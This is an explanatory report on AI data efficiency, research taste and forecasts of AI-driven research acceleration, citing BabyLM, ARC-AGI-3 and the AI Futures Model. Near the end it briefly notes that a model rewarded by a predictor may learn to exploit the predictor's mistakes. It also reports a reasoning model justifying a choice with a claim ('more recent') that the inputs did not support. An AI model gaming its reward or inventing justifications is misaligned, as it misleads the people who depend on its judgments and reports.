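The BabyLM contest uses similar amounts of text but tests models on language skills. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models, most trained on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers also limited training to about ten passes over the text, because a child does not hear the same sentences hundreds of times.

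In the main 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. That design scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, and the best new entry scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, a new entry won by 58.3 to 57.3. Many teams trained their models on easier text first, as adults do with children, but the best results again came from changing the training task or the network.

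Some of the models came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. All of them did worse than people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. Learning grammar therefore seems to take much less text than learning to understand language. For 2026, the organisers have kept the same two word limits and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

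The organisers also wanted to test the models by giving them instructions and examples in the prompt, without further training. They gave up because models trained on so little text did not learn reliably from context. They cite earlier work which found that networks develop the circuits for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 10 to 20 times as much language as an adult has taken in, so even the ability to learn quickly from context takes a lot of training data.

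### How much of the gap these methods close

Llama 3.1 trained on about 75,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood. A gain of 12.9 times would reduce that to about 5,800 times. Multiplying the Slowrun gain by the best gains from rewriting, hidden tokens and the feedback network would give a total of about 42 times, which would still leave a gap of about 1,800 times. That estimate is very generous, and the real total would probably be lower because several of these methods prevent the same overfitting. Kim and colleagues found that rewriting and ensembles combine well, but that distilling a model into a copy of itself added nothing to an ensemble.

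The models in these experiments are also weak. Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble scored 49% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that usually offer four choices. It had trained on fewer than the 100 million words a 12-year-old has heard.

Whether the gains would hold at larger scales is disputed. In their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve for each method. The curves had nearly the same E and α and differed mainly in A. If E and α are exactly equal, the gain is

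D′/D = (A_baseline / A_new)^(1/α)

which does not depend on D, so a method that saves four-fifths of the data at 200 million tokens would do the same at 15 trillion. But 15 trillion is over 9,000 times the largest amount they tested.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In experiments training models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated and paraphrased text, extra compute became a worse substitute for data as models got larger and data more plentiful. Frontier models are large and have plenty of data, so small experiments are a poor basis for expecting a tenfold saving at the frontier. The two findings could still both be right, since this paper did not study ensembles.

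In the Chinchilla formula, having little data hurts models of every size equally. Xu and colleagues found that it hurts larger models more when models train repeatedly on a small collection. An extremely large model might therefore reduce the data needed by even less than the factor of seven that the formula gives.

The biggest data saving reported outside the contests came from training an existing model on more mathematics. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from replacing poor settings in the original recipe, since smaller batches raised a single copy's score from 30.6% to 34.5%.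 Still, the result suggests that a broadly trained model can learn more of a subject from much less text than developers have been using.

### The argument that training is paid for once

Many people at AI companies think the training gap hardly matters. Patel's June essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) sets out their argument before replying to it. A developer trains a model once and runs it in billions of sessions. Spreading 15 trillion training tokens over a billion sessions gives only 15,000 tokens per session. A person's education can't be copied, so each new employee has to be trained separately.

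On this view, the important measure is how well the finished model learns within a session, and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks has been improving that. The same argument applies to continual learning. If an employee needs six months to become useful, a model with a long enough context could hold six months of experience without changing its weights.

The argument is sound for any skill that developers can teach in advance. A model that needed an enormous amount of training to learn programming is no less useful for it. Patel's reply is about skills that developers can't teach this way because there isn't much material to practice on.

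### Verifiable tasks and repeatable tasks

Patel tries to explain why, in mid-2026, models were improving much more slowly at using a computer the way an office worker does than at programming, even though computer use is easy to check. An item, for example, has either been ordered or not. He thinks an important reason is that computer use is hard to repeat. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and ask each to add the same feature, but Amazon will detect and block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout on its website.

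A task is repeatable, or "grindable" in Patel's word, if a model can attempt it many times from the same starting point. A task can be verifiable without being repeatable, or the reverse.

| | Easy to repeat | Hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to verify** | Adding a feature to a copied software project | Ordering from a live website, winning a court case or an election |
| **Hard to verify** | Writing an essay on a set question | Setting a company's long-term strategy |

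Repetition matters because reinforcement learning often assigns credit by comparing attempts at the same task. In one common algorithm, the training signal for each attempt, or rollout, is its score minus the average score of all attempts at that task. If 300 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and success scores 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.3. Each success gets a signal of +0.7 and each failure gets −0.3, so training moves the model towards whatever the successful attempts had in common. With a single attempt, the score equals the average, so the signal is zero.

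Other algorithms can learn from a single attempt by estimating how well it should have gone, but one result still leaves the cause unclear. A business that fails after three years might have had the wrong product, hired badly or been unlucky. Its founder can't find out which by rerunning those years many times with one decision changed.

Simulation is the obvious way round this. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack for agents to practise on, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI systems can build them accurately themselves. He doubts that the method extends to politics or to founding a company. To simulate an electorate accurately, the builder would already need to understand voters, which is what the model was supposed to learn. AI research includes both kinds of task, because small training runs are cheap enough to repeat often but frontier runs are too expensive.

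The companies answer that a model need not practise every skill. After enough varied tasks, it should have learned how to plan, recover from mistakes and learn from new information, and could apply those abilities to an election or a new company. Patel calls this an open empirical question, but he sees a hint of trouble in Amodei's remark to him that performance may degrade when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Patel infers that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones either. The inference is weak, as Patel half admits, because Amodei was explaining a technical limit on context length, which developers can address by training on longer contexts.

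### Knowledge, adaptation and longer-run learning

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, from fluid intelligence. He divides fluid intelligence into short-term adaptation and learning over longer periods, which may amount to sample efficiency. He thinks models have a lot of crystallized intelligence, are less able to adapt in the short term, and are least able to learn over long periods.

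People who know more also tend to have higher fluid intelligence, because everyone has limited time and memory and quick learners accumulate more knowledge. Models have far more time to train and seem able to memorise far more. A model that knows as much as an expert may therefore learn much more slowly than the expert. Greenblatt thinks people often overestimate models for this reason.

One objection is that models lack practice at long tasks. They have trained on puzzles, bug fixes and other short jobs, and have hardly ever had to adapt over several days. On this view, the weakness would shrink as developers made training tasks longer. The counterargument is that a person who had done only varied eight-hour school projects could probably manage a year-long one, after a difficult start, by learning from the project itself. The reply is that good researchers have usually already completed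 a few long projects. Both sides accept that people need only a few examples, so lack of practice may be part of the problem, but it does not fully explain the difference in efficiency.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The best-known test of short-term adaptation is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) designed to exclude language and specialist knowledge as far as possible. Its tasks are simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan a sequence of moves. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

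In the spring, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the game worked.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On July 24, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed a new record of 30.2% for that model. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

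The number of actions is more relevant to sample efficiency than the score, because each action is one piece of experience with the game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model works out the rules, it usually finishes about as efficiently as a person does. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

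Astra's score depends heavily on what the software around the model, called the harness, lets it keep from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while a second harness also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. At the same maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the second, which was the one used for the comparison with human players. The weights were the same, so the 36-point difference came from memory rather than better training.

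Such settings caused an argument even before Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI used newer settings to challenge the July ranking. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built agent that scored 100% on the public games in July by building a small simulation of each game and testing it against what had happened in the game.

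Astra's result is strong evidence that models can now learn some new things from as little experience as people need. It doesn't settle Patel's question, because these games are the sort of task he would expect models to master. The games have fixed rules, clear goals and no chance events, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones for practice. ARC Prize describes the test as tightly bounded and does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence. In Greenblatt's terms, the games test adaptation over one session rather than learning over months.

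### What continual learning would add

A model normally loses what it learned in a session when the session ends. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's compute goes to running models for users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet it produces the most useful information, such as what an organisation really needs and which mistakes a model makes in practice. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who reads endless case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship.

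Longer contexts would preserve some of this experience, but a model has to store intermediate results for every token in its context, so it needs more memory as the context grows. Patel also thinks people learn partly by compressing experience, which forces them to keep the general lesson and drop the detail. Putting the lesson into the model's weights would do something similar, and the model could then use it in every later session.

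Written notes are a partial substitute. Astra developed its own shorthand for the games, which is also a form of compression, and used it to record rules, positions and unfinished plans. But notes help only with what a model can put into words, and they take up space in each session that needs them. What the junior researcher learns in Patel's mentoring example would be hard to write down.

Research has demonstrated parts of continual learning. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, small models predicted text better after pausing to go over what they had just read. Kim and colleagues showed in mathematics that developers can add to a trained model's knowledge with far less text than usual, though the researchers chose and prepared the text themselves. Neither experiment directly tested Greenblatt's longer-run learning, which would require a model to learn from months of ordinary work, where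 nobody scores the results and new training can overwrite old skills.

### How fast the gap is closing

The published results do not give a reliable rate of improvement for training. The Slowrun contest is the closest thing to a consistent series, and its gain rose from 10 times in March 2026 to 12.9 times by June. The first tenfold gain took only weeks, largely because entrants could apply known methods such as ensembles to a problem few people had worked on. Neither that early pace nor the slower one after March is a good guide to the next few years. Even if researchers found another tenfold saving every year, and every saving worked at full scale, closing a 75,000-fold gap would take almost five years.

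Training set size is no better a measure, because a developer with more text available will use it whether or not its methods have improved. Meta, for example, used far more text for Llama 4 Scout than for Llama 3.1, which widened the gap in data. A proper measurement would track how much data the best current method needs to reach a fixed level of skill, at close to frontier scale. Companies could do this internally, but the public experiments are thousands of times smaller.

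Learning within a session has improved much faster, at least on short, well-defined problems. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in well under a year, though part of the rise came from better use of memory. The scores are now too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure further progress. No comparable series of scores exists for learning that takes weeks or months, which long research projects need most, so we don't know how fast it is improving.

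## Why better experiment choice works like more computing power

Research taste determines which experiments a researcher runs, and sample efficiency determines how much they learn from each result. Taste matters more as coding gets faster. Suppose a team takes two weeks to write an experiment and two days to run it. Its progress is limited mainly by its own work, and it rarely waits for chips. If agents can write the experiment in an hour, the team soon has more experiments ready than its chips can run, and progress depends on which ones it runs first.

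### Why fast coding gives only a modest speedup

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company that automates its own research. A supplement to it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), divides research into experiment implementation and experiment selection, meaning research taste.

An AI system might code as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and in many copies, so that coding speeds up about 100 times. One estimate is that research as a whole would then go only about five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to do next.

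Labs already keep their chips busy by running one team's experiments while another team writes code, so faster coding helps mainly by letting a lab use its chips better.

| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Estimated change in research speed |
|---|---|
| The most important project can use most of the chips | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Agents catch bugs early and stop runs that have given their answer | 1.2 to 2 times |
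| Each experiment tests more variables | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Copies of one AI system share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The factor in the top row has the largest effect. Today, giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could go almost five times as fast. The estimates multiply to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5 and describe as a guess.

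Beyond these gains, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" unless experiment selection improves too. Latency here is the time a run takes to finish.

Some critics use Amdahl's law to argue that better selection can't help much either. If automation makes a fraction *f* of the work instantaneous, the whole job speeds up by at most 1/(1 − *f*). For example, if implementation takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, instant selection can only double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better selection also makes each experiment more valuable. If a laboratory runs the same number of experiments but learns three times as much from each, progress triples. Their argument holds if experiments that good exist and someone can recognise them in advance.

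### How far extra labor can go without extra compute

Many people doubt that AI systems could keep improving AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections. Economists express it with a formula for two inputs that need each other:

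R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R is the pace of research, and C and L are compute and research labor, all relative to today's levels. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, so R approaches a ceiling. If C stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, close to Forethought's figure of about 30. R approaches it slowly. Ten times the labor makes research 2.8 times as fast, a hundred times makes it 6 times as fast, and a million times makes it about 24 times as fast.

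The ceiling gets higher as ρ approaches zero, and at zero it disappears. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and labor replace each other, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies had needed the two in fixed proportions, wages should have taken up a growing share of research budgets. That didn't happen, which suggests that compute and labor are good substitutes.

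The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive, yet companies spent more on them, which suggests that extra labor achieves almost nothing without more such experiments. We can't tell from the data which version is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company divided its compute between research and training as OpenAI did in 2024.

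### Taste in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced their earlier forecast with the AI Futures Model, which treats taste as a separate quantity. Two of its equations are

RE = T × X

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × RE

Research effort (RE) is experiment throughput (X) multiplied by taste (T). Throughput depends on coding labor and experiment compute. Taste is the value of the experiments a company chooses, with the value of a median researcher's choices set to 1.

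Software efficiency (S) doubles when developers need half as much compute to train an equally good AI system. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by S. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.6 and S has risen tenfold, the same research effort makes S grow about a quarter as fast as before, because 10^−0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Throughput in this model has a ceiling of the kind described above, though its height is very uncertain. The builders' 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labor is 2 to about 200 times. Because taste multiplies throughput, better taste can speed up progress even when more coding no longer helps.

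The equations also show how much extra compute would have the same effect as a given improvement in taste. When coding labor is plentiful, throughput grows as C^0.65 by default, where C is experiment compute. Research effort is then proportional to T × C^0.65, where T is taste, so doubling taste has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.65), or about 2.9.

The exchange rate between taste and compute depends on how much extra compute speeds up research. Drawing on informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that frontier researchers would work at 40% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute, which implies that research speed scales with compute to the power of about 0.4. Doubling taste would then have the same effect as using 5.7 times the compute. A laboratory with poor taste needs more compute to make up for it when extra compute helps less. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly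 measure experimental taste as a compute multiplier.

### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

Better software produces more capable AI systems, which should have better taste and so improve the software faster. The AI Futures Model assumes that taste grows as a power of effective compute. If training compute stays fixed, taste (T) is therefore proportional to S^m, where S is software efficiency. With m at 0.8, for example, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

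Suppose throughput also stays fixed, and let *k* stand for all the constants. Substituting for research effort gives

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × kS^m = kS^(1+m−β)

Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt)/S = kS^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, the growth rate rises as S rises, so progress accelerates through better taste alone, without extra chips or coding. The model's builders call this a taste-only singularity. If m is less than β, ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves, and growth slows.

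Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the previous one. The table shows ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain in efficiency, assuming β is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year. The numbers are only examples.

| m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
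| 0.4 | 1.15 times | 42 months | 20 years |

When m is 0.8, software efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 7.7 years. That is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point, and the full model includes an upper limit on taste.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general condition. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, adding up all its effects on that rate. In the equations above, a 1% rise in S changes dS/dt by (1 − β)% directly and by m% through taste, so the total is more than 1% exactly when m is greater than β.

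The AI Futures Model had no direct measurements of how fast taste improves, so it used an estimate based on how quickly AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on other tasks. Small errors matter, since changing m by 0.2 in either direction was enough to account for the differences between the rows of the table.

### What taste is worth when experiments differ in value

An older simulation, which Lifland wrote in early 2024, models taste more concretely. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it was promising but did not have time to explore it in detail. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, the simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has its own value and its own times for design, coding, running and analysis. Ten research teams work through the pool, each running up to three experiments at once.

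Each time a team can start another experiment, it draws T experiments at random, where T is the team's taste, and runs the one with the highest value relative to the staff time it needs. A team with a taste of 10 therefore runs the best of ten random experiments, while a team with a taste of 1 runs whichever one it draws.

The benefit depends on how much experiments differ in value. If F(v) is the chance that one experiment is worth less than *v*, the chance that the best of T experiments is worth less than *v* is F(v)^T. The median value of the best experiment is therefore the *v* at which F(v) = 0.5^(1/T).

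The next table illustrates this formula with two made-up pools of experiments, in which a typical experiment is worth 1. It isn't evidence about real experiments, and it ignores differences in staff time. In the even pool, every value from 0 to 2 is equally likely. The skewed pool is lognormal, as in the simulation, so most experiments are worth little and a few are worth a lot. The logarithms of its values have a standard deviation of 1, which makes the top 1% of experiments worth at least ten times a typical one.

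| Experiments considered (T) | Value of the best, even pool | Value of the best, skewed pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 24.5 |

In the even pool, a team that considers ten experiments already gets most of the possible benefit, and perfect taste could at most double the value of a typical choice. In the skewed pool, going from 100 experiments to 1,000 still doubles the value. T here is the number of experiments considered, whereas in the later AI Futures Model it is the value that results.

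Real experiments are probably closer to the skewed pool, though the evidence is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, with a factor of 3.25 from taste alone. The even pool can't produce a 3.25-fold gap between good researchers and the best. In the skewed pool, considering about 185 experiments instead of 10 would produce it. But the survey was small, and the respondents were guessing about a hypothetical company.

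*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a LessWrong post, argues from gaps between human researchers that AI systems could become far better than any human at choosing experiments. The best researchers seem to learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile, despite having similar experience and brains of nearly the same size. If such small differences have such a large effect, the larger differences possible between AI systems could have a much larger one. But a researcher's record also reflects luck, colleagues and access to chips, any of which could produce a few outstanding careers even if taste varied much less.

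### What the equations leave out

The AI Futures Model represents each researcher's taste as a single number and assumes that these numbers follow a lognormal distribution. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median taste. Extending the distribution to nine standard deviations gives about 3.7^3, or 50 times the median. Nobody has observed a researcher that far above the rest, so the figure depends entirely on the assumed distribution. The model also treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, although a few senior people may set the direction for everyone else.

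Taste may also vary between kinds of research. An AI system might be excellent at choosing experiments that make code run faster but poor at choosing new network designs. Cunningham and colleagues show why that could make an acceleration short-lived. If training needs two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and good experiments cut the compute for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency has then roughly doubled, and further work on the improved process saves almost nothing.

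The argument also assumes that what researchers learn from small experiments holds for large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements apparently help only with a lot of training compute. A researcher who relied on results from small AI systems would miss those improvements and might pick others that stop helping at larger scale. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them, and they might find more improvements at small scale if the supply of chips stopped growing.

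This also affects the compute bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's less hopeful version, a laboratory that can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. They hold that ability constant. If AI systems became better at it, the same chips would support much more research, even if only frontier experiments count.

Better taste doesn't make an experiment run faster. Suppose a project needs twelve month-long runs, each designed from the results of the last. Someone with better taste might get the same answer in four, which would triple the pace. But the speedup can't exceed a factor of twelve as long as the project needs at least one run. The equation RE = T × X omits this limit because it includes no minimum waiting time. The Tastularity post suggests that someone with enough taste could avoid the limit by inferring the answer from experiments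 that others have already done.

### Making up for poor taste with compute or mass trial

A laboratory could also speed up its research by adding compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory whose experiment compute grew that fast would take just under a year to match the effect of doubling its taste, assuming that doubling is equivalent to a 2.9-fold increase in compute. Research could therefore speed up a lot without any improvement in taste, although this would not support the argument that software alone could drive an acceleration.

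METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) takes this approach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps the same basic growth equation but drops the separate taste term, treating early taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires. It also makes labor and compute closer substitutes than the AI Futures Model does, so more labor always helps somewhat. If AI goes from doing half of research tasks to 99%, human labor per remaining task rises 50-fold, but with a typical labor exponent of 0.2, research goes only 2.2 times as fast. Much of the progress in METR's model comes from growing compute. METR accepts that AI systems with superhuman taste could make progress much faster than this.

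Running many experiments can also substitute for taste. A laboratory with no taste can find the best of ten experiments by running all ten. This takes ten times the compute, but the laboratory also gets the results of the other nine, and it can run them all at the same time to avoid a longer wait. This is practical when experiments are small and a computer can score them. Compute for TasteVal's sample task costs about $100 per attempt, so a hundred attempts cost about $10,000. A hundred runs at $10 million each would cost $1 billion, nearly a fifth of what Patel says a company like OpenAI spends on experiments in a year.

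AI companies already run many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of its products. Better research taste could therefore save a lot of compute, although some of that 90% went to training AI systems that the company never released rather than to testing ideas.

Running more AI researchers is different from running more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a great one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that depend on one another, some of which AI systems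 can't yet do. If AI systems can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labor makes research less than six times as fast under his main assumptions.

The Radford example appeals to intuition, and it is most convincing for work that nobody can score. If a thousand weak researchers have a reliable test, they can keep whatever passes and need less judgment to select good ideas. Without a test, somebody still has to judge which of their thousand proposals is worth a $10 million run.

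## How research taste is learned, by people and by models

People learn research taste mostly by doing research. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, thinks that talent matters but most taste comes from experience. He compares a new researcher's intuition to an untrained network, which needs many varied examples, though researchers get very few.

Researchers often find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to find out whether a whole project was a good idea. A researcher who starts a project every six months gets 20 such results in ten years, and they are hard to interpret because a sensible project can fail through bad luck or a bug. Nanda therefore expects people to develop taste in designing experiments sooner than taste in choosing problems.

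Nanda advises researchers to find more examples and learn more from each one. Mentors may be the best source, because they can give feedback in minutes that a project would take months to provide. He suggests guessing a mentor's answer before asking and, if the guess was wrong, working out why. Papers provide more examples, though they over-represent successful research. Researchers can also write down a prediction before each experiment and check it afterwards, which teaches them more than only noting whether the experiment worked.

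### Taste as a stock that wears out

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in AI, treats taste as a stock of capital, like the machinery in a factory. It grows as researchers observe experiments, at a rate set by their sample efficiency. It shrinks as they forget things and as the field moves on to questions their experience doesn't cover. A simple equation expresses the idea:

dK/dt = en − δK

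K is the stock of taste, n is the number of experiments observed each year, e is the taste gained from each one, and δ is the fraction of the stock lost each year. The stock levels off when gains equal losses, at K = en/δ. For example, if a researcher observes 50 experiments and loses 20% of the stock each year, the stock levels off at the amount of taste gained from 250 fresh experiments. If the field speeds up and the loss rises to 40%, the level falls to 125.

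Sourbut's account is a problem for the idea of a taste-only singularity, in which taste rises with every improvement in software. In this account, if better taste doubled the pace of research without more experiments, old experience would go out of date faster while new experience arrived at the same rate. Taste would then decline unless AI systems also learned more from each experiment.

Sourbut thinks an AI system could choose experiments better by observing far more of them, learning more from each one, or deliberating much longer before choosing.

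AI systems can clearly learn from more observation, because every copy of a model can use what any other copy has recorded. *Scientist World* (2026), a project in which AI agents carry out research, has already produced about 6,400 hours of recorded work. An average attempt takes 5.4 hours and includes 25 experiments, which implies about 30,000 experiments in all. A person would take just over three years to work 6,400 hours and would run far fewer experiments in that time.

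Sourbut expects longer deliberation to have sharply diminishing returns. If deliberating means generating many ideas and choosing the best, and the ideas' values follow a bell curve, then the best of 10 ideas is typically about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, each tenfold increase can add more. But both calculations assume the system can recognise the best idea, which already takes taste. Sourbut also acknowledges that real reasoning can do better by refining earlier ideas.

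*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well models could predict the effects of proposed changes to a language model's training or operation. The tests used over 2,600 records of experiments that had taken 171,000 hours on H100 chips, or about $430,000 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In tests with 13 models, this knowledge could help more than switching models or reasoning for longer.

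There is less evidence that models can learn taste from a few examples. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to predict the preferences of seven quantum-algorithm researchers, each of whom had compared 15 pairs of proposals. Learning from one researcher's choices is a little like learning from a mentor. A general model of what makes a proposal promising scored 0.680 out of 1 on new comparisons. Adding examples of each researcher's choices raised the score only to 0.693, or roughly one more correct answer across the 70 test comparisons. Some researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, which supports Sutskever's view that good researchers have different tastes.

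### Training on which ideas worked

Several groups have instead trained models on thousands of past outcomes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had worked better, meaning which did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They took the pairs from conference papers and used 6,000 for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the knowledge cut-off of the model they trained, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

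The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. Before fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a search tool that found related papers. Fine-tuning raised that to 77%.

They also recruited 25 experts in language processing, in groups of five, to judge 45 of the pairs. The majority view was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have given 27 correct answers, two fewer than the system.

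The system also judged 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. It was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Every pair also compared a new method with a baseline, so a model could gain an advantage just from knowing how often new methods fail. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of good judgment about new ideas.

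The same 6,000 training pairs raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more recent AI research. If so, a model that knows more about a field can gain more taste from the same training data. Even if training sample efficiency is poor in pretraining, it may be much better at this later stage.

Small models can also learn the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on most of these pairs scored 77.1% on the test pairs, while GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. But the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the 77.1% does not measure how well the model predicts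 the success of ideas from later years.

On the main test in each project, models did best when trained to give an answer without explaining it. This fits Nanda's description of part of taste as a gut feeling that develops from seeing many examples. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, it scored only 48%. Reinforcement learning worked better for Mule and colleagues, whose reasoning models scored about 69–73% on the main test. On less familiar material, one of these models beat the model that only gave answers, by 67.5% to 63.4% on Wen and colleagues' test and by 49.1% to 45.7% in fields other than language processing. But its explanations often became superficial. For example, it called an idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

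Real outcomes take a lot of resources to collect, so some researchers train models to predict them. Jaffe and Sherburn regard predicting results as a useful part of experimental taste, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine-learning program would print, including its errors and scores. It matched the real output for 77.9% of unseen programs, compared with 41.1% for much larger models without this training.

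*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose experiments and rewards it for proposals that a predictor scores highly. This avoids running every proposed experiment, but the model may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, which only real experiments can correct.

### Training on citations and journal decisions

A benchmark result shows whether an idea worked, but not whether the problem was worth studying. To teach models to judge whether a problem is worth studying, researchers have used other scientists' reactions as a training signal.

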